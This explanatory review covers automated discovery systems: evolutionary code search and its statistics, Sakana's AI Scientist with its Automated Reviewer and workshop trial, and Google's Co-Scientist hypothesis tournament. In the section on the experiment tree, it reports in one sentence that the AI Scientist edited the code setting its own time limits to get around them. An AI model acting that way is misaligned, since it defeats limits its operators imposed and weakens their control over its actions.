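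Across nine problems, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. The table shows results for five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published scores for reference. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
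|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Making the overlap curve box-like (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Placing points so that no three form a small triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| An uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

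The results are stronger evidence against the elaborate parts of the loop than against iteration. Sequential sampling, which also builds on earlier programs, did better overall than independent sampling. The difference was clearer in a separate test on ten machine learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions, on six of the ten, and independent sampling beat it on two. In a third test, on ten programming tasks with a limit of 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

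Prompts made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known sum, a suggestion to put larger circles near the centre, and the name of a software package that can optimise the radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. If developers write a detailed prompt for their own system and a basic one for its rival, they may credit their search method with gains that came from the prompt.

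Reformulating the problem mattered even more. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from the mathematics of waves, AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that for $20. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and be easier to optimise. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. None of them could have made this change, because a person had fixed the class of functions before the search began.

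Gideoni and colleagues expected the kissing number problem to reward methods that build on earlier attempts, but independent and sequential sampling both stopped at 438 on a $20 budget, far below the record of 593. This comparison can't rule out that a good archive would matter more in a longer search with expert help. Gideoni and colleagues think their findings would hold with larger budgets. They cite a later study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs when experiments cost hundreds of dollars.

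### Why comparisons of a few runs mislead

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of the nine problems because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. Other groups often run each system three times and compare the best scores, but the results depend heavily on chance with either approach.

Suppose harnesses A and B are the same program under two names. On the circle problem, each run has a 20% chance of reaching 2.635 and otherwise gets stuck at 2.620. A team runs each harness three times and reports its best score. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is

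1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

The chance that A succeeds and B doesn't is therefore 0.488 × 0.512, or about 25%, and the chance that B succeeds and A doesn't is the same. So the team would declare a winner between two identical harnesses in about half of all such comparisons.

With five runs each, this would still happen 44% of the time. If A succeeded 40% of the time and B 20%, the team would need about 80 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If both succeeded 20% of the time but the team ran A ten times while developing it and B only once, A would have an 89% chance of at least one success and B only 20%.

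The best score is still a reasonable measure, since a mathematician who wants a new record needs only one good run. But the best of a few runs varies a lot, so researchers need to know how much it varies before they credit a harness with an improvement.

### Thirty harnesses and 3.1 million rollouts

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured this variation directly in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. Their baseline asks the model for several variants of the best program found so far, scores them and repeats the process from the new best. Novikov and colleagues did not test this simple alternative to MAP-Elites and islands.

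Gupta and colleagues then added features one at a time. Some versions became more like OpenEvolve, the open system modelled on AlphaEvolve, with a larger archive, occasional random choices of parent, extra programs in the prompt and finally islands. Others became more like tree search, which scores a program partly by its best descendant and gives a bonus to programs tried less often. They compared 30 harnesses using four models on three mathematical problems, or 12 model-problem combinations. The experiments used more than 3.1 million rollouts, and within each combination every harness had the same number per run.

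For each combination, they ran the baseline 30 or 100 times and each other harness five times. To see how good the best of five baseline runs could be through luck alone, they drew five baseline runs at random, noted the best score, and repeated this 100,000 times. A harness did unusually well if the best of its five runs beat nearly all of these best scores.

Some features helped in particular cases. For example, choosing a random earlier program as the parent some of the time helped the smallest model pack circles, but it lowered scores in other combinations. A larger archive of top programs, without random choices, gave no significant gain in any of the 12 combinations.

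The best harness overall was only slightly more complicated than the baseline. It modified the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%. It beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 combinations in 91% of random draws. The full OpenEvolve-style versions ranked lowest, at 3%.

Even the winner's lead could have been luck. With 30 harnesses, one or two would probably pass the usual 5% significance test even if none were better than the baseline. The winner's p-value was 0.023 before correcting for the number of harnesses, but 0.678 afterward, which is far from significant. No other harness was significantly better than the baseline either.

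This doesn't prove that all the harnesses are equally good, because five runs can miss a real difference. The low score of the OpenEvolve-style versions doesn't prove that they are worse either, because the test could detect only improvements. The models were also fairly small, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Today's strongest models are much more capable and might make better use of a varied archive. Each run was also short, at 160 to 1,600 rollouts, and islands and niches might need longer runs to be worthwhile. All three tasks were mathematical problems with quick evaluations, so the results may not carry over to kernels or warehouse routes.

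Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the harness during the search instead. A run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. They therefore simulated starting 12 different harnesses and keeping the best five after a quarter of a run, the best two at halfway and the best one at three-quarters. This used as many rollouts as five full runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs and 84.54% for five randomly chosen harnesses run to the end, so most of the gain came from stopping weak runs early.

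### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined what happened during runs to find where the gains came from. They recorded 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical problems and ten programming contest tasks. Each run had 100 iterations, and together the runs contain more than 10,000 different programs.

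A model judge sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type changed only numbers, such as a step size or the number of attempts, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed the algorithm's structure as for edits that didn't, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient. Edits that brought in an outside software library had the highest ratio, 3.58, but this figure is the least reliable of the three. There were only 104 such edits, and this was the only type on which the judge didn't agree well with a human who labelled a sample of edits without seeing the judge's labels.

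The systems also kept writing code they had already deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this may be useful, since restoring a line can undo a bad change. But a model that isn't shown the changes earlier attempts made and abandoned may repeat them, so Pelleriti and colleagues suggest putting a program's deletion history in the prompt.

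Most programs were not ancestors of the best one. The median chain from the starting program to the best one had six steps for mathematical problems and four for programming tasks, out of 100 iterations. Programs outside this chain may still have helped, because some systems also put them in the prompt as examples. But with chains this short, the search can't be relying on a long build-up of small changes.

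Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from adjusting numerical constants. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and had a model pick the constants worth changing. They tuned these constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the scores so far to choose which values to try next, and left the rest of the code unchanged. The method had only 24 evaluations per program.

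This tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases, the researchers compared the tuned program's score with the final best score of the original run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. In one run on a triangle problem, the evolutionary search reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of the run gave 0.886. Fifteen programs is a small sample, and all of them came from mathematics. The results suggest that researchers could stop asking a language model for new programs earlier and let a cheaper method choose the numbers. They would still need the earlier part of the search, which gave the tuned programs their structure.

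A high final score can also overstate what the search achieved. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from the programming tasks on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public scores on at least 30% of the tasks they were tested on.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested the role of luck. They took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. The prompt, which included earlier programs and feedback, was therefore enough to achieve much of the score, and the rest depended partly on chance in the model's reply. This fits with Gupta and colleagues' finding that repeating a simple method five times is hard to beat.

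### One prompt per problem

If a better model can replace much of the machinery around it, a strong enough model might find new results without an archive. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is the largest piece of evidence so far. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, and OpenAI posted the work as 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of these the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

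The 9% can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's 23 improvements on 67 problems. Georgiev and colleagues mostly chose problems with a numerical score, and many of their improvements were in the later decimal places. A model that writes proofs can also work on questions with no such score, where an evaluator like the one for circle packing can't be used. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's internal Astra model, including the existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite algebraic structures that no family of finite ones can approximate.

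The release shows that a model can produce hundreds of new results without people building an evolutionary search for each problem, but the model may still have searched on its own. After a single prompt, a reasoning model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again many times before it answers, which is some of the work that AlphaEvolve's loop does with separate calls. To find out what an archive still adds, researchers would have to give the same strong model the same problems and the same amount of computing, with and without an archive.

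## The AI Scientist: from idea to finished paper

The AI Scientist automates the whole process of producing a machine learning paper, from choosing an idea to writing the manuscript. Such papers usually need experiments, whereas the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 needed proofs. Researchers at Sakana AI and several universities described the first version of the AI Scientist in 2024 and the second in April 2025. *Nature* published their account of both, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, in March 2026.

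The AI Scientist proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer, writes a paper and then reviews it. Version 2 changed the idea, experiment and writing phases.

| | 2024 version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting code** | People write a working template for each topic | A model writes the code from scratch |
| **Ideas** | Variations on what the template can do | Proposals that resemble a paper's abstract |
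| **Experiments** | Up to five, one after another | A branching tree, with several running at once |
| **Figures** | No model looks at them | A model that can read images checks them |
| **Writing** | One section at a time | A full draft, then rounds of revision |

### Growing an archive of ideas

The 2024 version starts from a template and a simple seed idea. One template trains small networks on arithmetic to study grokking, in which a network suddenly starts getting new examples right long after it has mastered its training examples. Its seed idea is to change the batch size, the number of examples the network learns from at each step. The system shows a model the template's code and all the ideas so far, then asks it for another. The model's first few ideas were to vary the size of the network, the training algorithm and the mix of training examples.

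This resembles AlphaEvolve's loop, since a language model keeps making variations on the contents of an archive. But the model rates its own ideas, from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, with no separate evaluator to score them. The model is instructed to give realistic ratings, but in the example run in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, it gave each of its first eight ideas an 8 or 9 for interestingness, and ratings like these are little help in choosing between ideas.

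To test novelty more strictly, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It can make up to ten rounds of queries, and each query returns the abstracts of the top ten results. The model then decides whether the idea is new, and the system discards it if it isn't. In version 2, the model must search the literature before it finalises a proposal, so the results can shape the idea.

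The check depends on the model generating the right queries, and the researchers acknowledge that the system can write a whole paper without detecting that someone has already explored the idea. Separate runs also tend to produce similar ideas. But one of its proposals closely resembled work later published in *Physica D* by a human team, who carried it out better.

### From a template to a tree of experiments

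In the 2024 version, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. If one crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four more times. Each experiment has two hours to run. The system sometimes tried to get around its time limits by editing the code that set them. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system turned 81 of 154 ideas on three templates into finished papers, which cost roughly $10 to $15 each.

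In the first version, people had to write a new template for every topic, and each change to the code built directly on the last experiment. Yamada and colleagues found that doing so often led to short-sighted experiments. Version 2 therefore arranges its experiments in a tree, where each node is one experiment with its plan, code, results and plots. Each of the four stages, from a first prototype to ablations, has its own tree. At the end of a stage, a model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there.

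In one example run, the system tested a way to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading clues. It used pictures of handwritten digits in which a network could learn to guess the digit from its colour instead of its shape. The proposed method penalised the network if its error changed when the colour faded to grey. The main score was worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the combination of digit and colour it handled worst.

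A branch begins when a model writes a short plan and a complete Python program. The system runs the program with a limit of one hour. If the program crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node as "buggy". If it finishes, a second script plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the plots. If that model finds a missing legend or a misleading plot, the system also marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, the system marks the node as working.

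The system then picks several nodes and adds a child to each. To repair a buggy node, a model reads the old program, its output and any comments on its plots, then writes a corrected program. In another run, one repair fixed a crash by leaving image data out of a table. To extend a working node, a model identifies the experiment's biggest problem, and the coding model then writes an improved version. The prompt for this step includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because the system later repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary.

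For the workshop trial, the system always chose a buggy node when it could, with repair depth limited to three. Later runs lowered the probability of choosing one to 20%, which left more of the budget for extending experiments that already worked.

In the first stage of the coloured-digits run, three programs for the same idea had worst-group accuracies of 70%, 95% and 96%. With a tree, the system can drop the weakest program, whereas the 2024 version would have had to build on whichever it wrote first. The second stage added coloured pictures of clothing and tuned the training settings. With the best settings, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 94.4% to 95.4% on digits but lowered it from 31.5% to 31.1% on clothing. In the third stage, the system refined the penalty, added tinted photographs and used a stronger network. The last stage produced ten ablations, including one that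 varied the strength of the colour clue during training.

Other models comment on the code and compare results, but a node can count as working without properly testing the idea.

### Writing the paper

After the experiments finish, a model condenses the log into a summary, and a script combines the results into final figures. A reasoning model then writes the whole paper from the summary, the figures and descriptions of the figures. For citations, the system searches Semantic Scholar in 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each paper it finds.

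The model revises the draft using comments from a formatting checker and from the image-reading model, which compares each figure with its caption and the text that discusses it. Going from idea to finished paper usually takes from several hours to 15 hours.

### How accurate the Automated Reviewer is

The last phase uses a separate component, the Automated Reviewer. OpenAI's o4-mini model reads the paper's text along with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model writes five reviews, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision to accept or reject. It then acts as the area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combines the five into a final decision. All five reviews come from the same model and prompt, so combining them reduces random variation but not errors that the model makes every time.

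To test the reviewer, the researchers compared its decisions with those of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which o4-mini might have seen in training, and a second set from 2025, after o4-mini's training data ended.

They also needed a human benchmark, because reviewers often disagree. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Of the 206 papers that the first committee accepted, the second accepted 99, or 48%. Of the 558 that the first rejected, the second rejected 462, or 83%. The average of these two percentages, called the balanced accuracy, is about 66%, compared with about 50% for random decisions.

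The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on the older papers and 66% on those from 2025. From this, the researchers conclude that it performs about as well as human reviewers, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake.

| | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it also rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021)** | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| **Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025)** | 83% | 48% | 66% |

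The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected. At these rates, if a conference accepted 32 of 100 submissions, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62, including 35 that the conference rejected. On the older papers, a program that rejected everything would have matched the Automated Reviewer's ordinary accuracy of 65%.

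Sakana AI also notes that the reviewer beat the human committees on F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that were right with the share of accepted papers it found. This comparison is weak because F1 tends to be higher when a larger share of the papers were accepted, as in the ICLR sample. Random decisions on the 2025 papers scored 0.48, almost the same as the human committees' 0.49 at NeurIPS.

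The reviewer's leniency depends partly on how its prompt is worded. When the researchers told it to reject papers if it was uncertain, it wrongly accepted 18% of rejected papers instead of 45%, but wrongly rejected 41% of accepted papers instead of 15%, so its balanced accuracy hardly changed. The test may also have made some decisions easier, because the rejected papers were original submissions, while the accepted ones were final versions that their authors could improve after review.

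Even a perfect score would only mean that the Automated Reviewer had predicted a conference's decisions. The reviewer doesn't search the literature, run code or look at experiment logs, so it can't catch a mistake that leaves no trace in the manuscript. The researchers saw a milder version of this problem in a paper generated by the 2024 system, about a network with separate branches for large and small features. The network performed better, but perhaps not for the reason the paper gave. They write that the Automated Reviewer only partly identified the paper's real weaknesses, and that seeing them took some expertise in the field.

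### Newer models, higher scores

The researchers then used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that the AI Scientist had written with models released between 2023 and mid-2025. Papers from newer models scored higher, a trend that Sakana AI calls a "scaling law", and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Papers from the best models averaged close to 4 on the NeurIPS scale. That score is a "borderline reject" for a conference, and the researchers consider it roughly borderline for a workshop.

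The trend is plausible, since better models write better code. When the researchers read papers from the 2024 version, they ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first and GPT-4o's second, which matches the automated scores. But o4-mini did all the grading behind the published trend from the text of the papers, so scores would also rise if newer models wrote more persuasive papers about equally weak experiments. To rule this out, people would have to check the code and results of a sample of papers from each model. The samples are also small, with only three or six papers behind each average.

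In a second test, papers scored higher when the system had more experiments to choose from, up to 32 nodes in the last two stages. Each average comes from 30 reviews, five for each of six papers. Repeated reviews of the same paper give a better estimate of its score, but don't show how much quality varies between papers. The published error bars may therefore make the trend look more certain than it is.

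### Three papers at a workshop

Human reviewers judged the system's work in a trial at the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on disappointing results in deep learning. The researchers had permission from the conference, the workshop's organisers and the University of British Columbia's ethics board. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing them. Three of the 43 papers reviewed were by the AI Scientist.

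People made many of the choices that led to the three papers, though nobody edited the papers themselves. They gave the system the workshop's theme and changed the prompt to get ideas for real-world applications. For one paper, they chose a dataset on crop pests and picked an idea that suited it. At each stage, they kept the most promising output. To select it, they checked whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the manuscript was properly formatted.

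| Paper | Ideas | Experimental runs | Drafts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compositional regularisation** | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| **Label noise and calibration** | 25, shared with the previous paper | 6 | 7 | Below |
| **Pest detection** | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

According to the *Nature* paper's supplement, people selected three papers from 161 ideas, 30 experimental runs and 37 drafts. Yamada and colleagues had earlier described a smaller pool of about 40 ideas.

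The first paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to before submitting, because they didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before the field had agreed on rules for it.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. The system had one accepted out of three, which is too small a sample to show that it is worse than a typical author, but its papers had also been heavily selected before submission. In their own review, the researchers agreed that only the first paper deserved a place at the workshop, and judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

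Two other companies ran similar trials around the same time, with systems called Carl and Zochi. The *Nature* paper describes both as less automated, because people edited Carl's text and steered Zochi's experiments.

### The flaw in the accepted paper

The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained a network to work out expressions such as 3 + 4, reading one symbol at a time. It added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next:

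total loss = prediction error + λ × average of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the representation at symbol t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to help the network with new expressions by making the representation change more smoothly. A stronger penalty made the changes smaller, but accuracy on the test expressions stayed the same or fell.

The result suited a workshop on disappointing findings. The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026) calls it "underwhelming" and explains that *Nature*'s editors were interested in how the work was done. The original proposal included tests on standard language benchmarks and machine translation, but the paper covered only short arithmetic expressions.

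The paper describes its test set as 200 expressions "not seen during training". The researchers examined the code and found that about 57% of the test expressions were also in the training set, because the program had generated both sets at random without removing duplicates. A network could answer more than half of the test from memory, so the test was a poor measure of how well the network handled new combinations. The penalty might still be useless, but this experiment is weak evidence either way.

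The formula was also misleading, because the paper defined hₜ as the network's hidden state, the memory it updates as it reads, while the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual symbols. The penalty therefore pushed neighbouring symbols such as 3 and + towards similar embeddings, regardless of what the network had computed so far. The paper also reported that adding an attention mechanism made little difference, but its own figure showed the network with attention reaching 100% accuracy, well above the version without it.

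Two of the three reviewers agreed to have their reviews published. They reasonably asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work and for tests on other networks or tasks. Neither mentioned the duplicates, and nothing in the paper gave them reason to suspect any. One summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state, as the paper had described it. The other gave a confidence score of 2, which means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

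Passing review therefore doesn't show that the AI Scientist did good research. The reviewers judged whether the paper asked an interesting question and whether its account of the experiments was believable. As peer reviewers usually do, they trusted that the experiments had been run as described. Human authors make mistakes like these too. Such mistakes are especially hard to spot at a workshop for negative results, because a method that fails and a faulty test of that method can produce very similar papers. Correct code was one of the selection criteria, but this paper was still selected.

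The researchers advise against taking the system's results "at face value" and suggest treating its papers as hints of ideas worth following up. In their assessment of the accepted paper, they list the duplicates but still rate it a borderline accept for a workshop, where authors often present preliminary work. They expect many of the errors to become rarer as models improve.

Yamada and colleagues respond to the objection that people chose the papers by arguing that the system would have produced the same three without any selection, along with many weaker ones. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would.

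This is a fair answer to the suspicion that people secretly wrote the papers. But a professor's judgment is also part of research, and people supplied it in this trial when they chose one draft from 24. The trial didn't measure how many of the system's papers are sound or how much expert time it takes to identify the sound ones, and a laboratory that wanted to use the system would need to know both.

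## Co-Scientist: ranking hypotheses by tournament

Co-Scientist produces a ranked list of hypotheses with reasons, references and suggested experiments. Unlike the AI Scientist, it doesn't run experiments or write papers. It ranks the hypotheses through a tournament in which a language model compares them in pairs and picks the winner of each match.

Google researchers first described the system in February 2025. In May 2026 *Nature* published their peer-reviewed paper alongside one on Robin, a similar system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of both papers, says that Google designed Co-Scientist for any scientific field but focused its first tests on biomedicine.

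### The agents and what passes between them

Co-Scientist's agents all use Gemini, but each has its own prompt and job. Suppose a researcher asks for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The system turns the request into a research plan that states the goal, the researcher's preferences and any constraints, such as considering only targets that existing drugs can act on. A supervisor agent then queues tasks, which six other agents carry out in parallel.

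| Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation** | The research plan and published papers | New hypotheses |
| **Reflection** | One hypothesis and the literature on it | A review of its correctness, quality and novelty |
| **Proximity** | All the hypotheses so far | A map of which ones resemble each other |
| **Ranking** | Two hypotheses and their reviews | A winner and two new ratings |
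| **Evolution** | The highest-rated hypotheses | Refined, combined or simplified versions |
| **Meta-review** | All the reviews and debates | Advice for the other agents, and the final report |

The Reflection agent first runs a quick check to discard ideas with obvious flaws, then reviews the rest using a literature search. In its most thorough review, it splits a hypothesis into separate assumptions. For example, a hypothesis might propose that an enzyme switches on scarring genes, so a drug that blocks the enzyme should reduce scarring. The agent would check whether scar-forming cells make the enzyme and whether the drug reaches the liver at a safe dose. One false assumption can invalidate a hypothesis that sounds convincing as a whole. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the system's computation goes into this kind of checking, which draws on web search and on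 databases of proteins and drug-like molecules.

The Evolution agent adds each revised hypothesis to the pool as a new entry and leaves the original unchanged, so a bad revision can't destroy a good idea. The new version then has to win its own matches. The pool works much like AlphaEvolve's archive, except that Co-Scientist can't run its candidates and can only compare descriptions of them.

The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up. If many proposals are criticized for omitting side effects, the agent records this, and the system adds the advice to the other agents' prompts in later rounds. The underlying model doesn't change, so what the system learns this way lasts only for that run.

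People wrote the agents' roles, the rules for arranging matches and the rating formula, while the models choose what to search for, what to propose, which objections matter and which hypotheses win. The supervisor falls in between. In the 2025 design, it allocates computing power and decides when to stop based on statistics such as how many hypotheses are waiting for review and whether the Generation or the Evolution agent has been producing better ones. Google DeepMind now describes it as a "freeform planner" that breaks a goal into steps, which suggests more freedom, but it still assigns jobs that people defined.

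### One match

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, and every new hypothesis starts at 1200. In each match, a model compares two hypotheses and their reviews, then picks the better one. For the leading hypotheses, it first writes a debate over several turns. Lower-ranked pairs get a single quick comparison, which saves computing for matches between the leaders. Co-Scientist pairs similar hypotheses more often than dissimilar ones and gives new or highly rated hypotheses more matches.

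Before each match, the ratings predict the result. If hypothesis A has rating Rₐ and hypothesis B has rating R_b, then A's expected score, which is its predicted chance of winning, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400)).

Suppose A is at 1200 and B is at 1400. The exponent is 200/400 = 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so A's expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. If A wins anyway, its actual score is 1, and its rating changes by

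K × (actual score − expected score) = 32 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 24 points.

K is the most one match can change a rating, and 32 is an illustrative value. A rises to about 1224 and B falls to about 1376. If A had lost, the more likely result given the ratings, it would have dropped only about 8 points.

These gains and losses cancel out if A actually wins 24% of its matches against opponents rated 200 points higher. Ratings therefore drift until they predict the results, then roughly settle. A hypothesis's rating estimates how often the judge will pick it over others in the pool.

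### What a rising rating means

The winner of a Co-Scientist match is whichever hypothesis Gemini rates higher, and Gemini also wrote both of them, so the result is not a matter of fact as it is in chess. If Gemini has wrongly learned that some enzyme drives scarring, the Generation agent may propose the enzyme, the Reflection agent may approve it and the Ranking agent may favor it. More matches would make the rating more precise without correcting the mistake. Searching the literature helps when somebody has published evidence against the idea, but for a new hypothesis there may be none.

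The Evolution agent makes the ratings harder to interpret, because it rewrites hypotheses that have done well using advice about what reviewers criticise. It could raise a hypothesis's rating by adding a missing control experiment, which is a real improvement, or by giving a more detailed and confident account of a mechanism that is no more likely to be true.

Some of the rise in a leading hypothesis's rating also comes from the way ratings are calculated. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. If the judge picks one over a typical rival 90% of the time, and its rivals stay near 1200, its rating climbs to about 1580 even if its text never changes. A late hypothesis that beats the early ones head to head is better evidence of progress, at least by the judge's standards.

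Google's researchers examined ratings across 203 research goals and found that both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose as Co-Scientist used more computing on a goal. Because the system's own judge produces these ratings, the researchers needed questions with known answers to test whether higher-rated hypotheses were more likely to be correct.

"Towards an AI co-scientist" tested the ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Co-Scientist produced competing answers to each question and ranked them in its usual way. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the ratings carry some information about correctness. But a model that can work through an exam question can often recognise the right answer when it sees it. Reasoning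 alone can't settle whether a particular drug will shrink a scar, because that depends on facts about cells that nobody has measured yet. The ratings could therefore be much less reliable on research questions than on exam questions.

The researchers also asked seven experts for 15 difficult problems from their own fields and their best guesses at solutions. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings than both the experts' guesses and other models' answers, but this result is hard to interpret because Co-Scientist produced the ratings itself.

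For 11 of the problems, experts instead ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ordering would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 problems a gap that small could easily be luck. Its outputs also received the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). The experts seem to have found the hypotheses decent and fairly original, which is a weaker endorsement than the rising ratings might suggest.

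### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Laboratory tests are a better check, because their results don't depend on how well someone has argued for a drug. Google's collaborators ran the first set on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, to look for new uses for existing drugs, known as drug repurposing. Co-Scientist assessed pairings of about 2,300 approved drugs with 33 types of cancer, and specialists chose which of its best suggestions to test.

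The researchers added each drug to leukaemia cells at increasing concentrations and measured how many cells survived. The usual measure of potency is the IC50, here the concentration that halves cell survival, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Three of the first five drugs worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar.

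The team then tested three suggestions that had no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. One of them, an experimental compound called KIRA6, was effective, with an IC50 of 13 nanomolar in one cell line but 517 and 817 nanomolar in two others. This sixtyfold difference between cell lines suggests that patients might also respond very differently. The *Nature* paper adds combinations of drugs and, according to Nature Asia, notes that all of these candidates would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

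Four successes out of eight is a useful yield for a laboratory, but it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed, because many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish and specialists had already filtered the list. To test the tournament itself, a laboratory would also have to try some low-ranked drugs, without telling the people who measure the cells how each drug had ranked. If the low-ranked drugs worked nearly as often as the high-ranked ones, the ranking would have added little.

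Researchers at Stanford asked Co-Scientist to find drug targets for liver fibrosis among the proteins that control which genes are active. It proposed three. The researchers tested drugs against them in hepatic organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory that can develop something like scarring. Drugs aimed at two of the three targets significantly reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved as a cancer treatment, which would make a clinical trial easier to start.

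The science writer David Gerard objected that scientists had already studied these drugs as treatments for liver fibrosis, according to ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025). If he is right, Co-Scientist's success is weaker evidence that it can find new leads. That wouldn't make the organoid results wrong, and choosing well from a large literature still has some value.

### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

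Co-Scientist's most famous result raised the same question more sharply. José Penadés of Imperial College London studies how bacteria pass genes to one another, including genes that resist antibiotics. Some of this transfer happens through phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and usually a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria.

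Penadés and his colleagues study stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands). These carry instructions for building a capsid but not a tail. Nearly identical cf-PICIs appear in different bacterial species, which is odd because a tail normally fits only a narrow range of hosts. After years of experiments, the team found that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria.

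Gottweis, Penades and colleagues put their research question to Co-Scientist before publishing their finding about a mechanism of gene transfer. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), they report that its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. They also assessed the next four hypotheses and found that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

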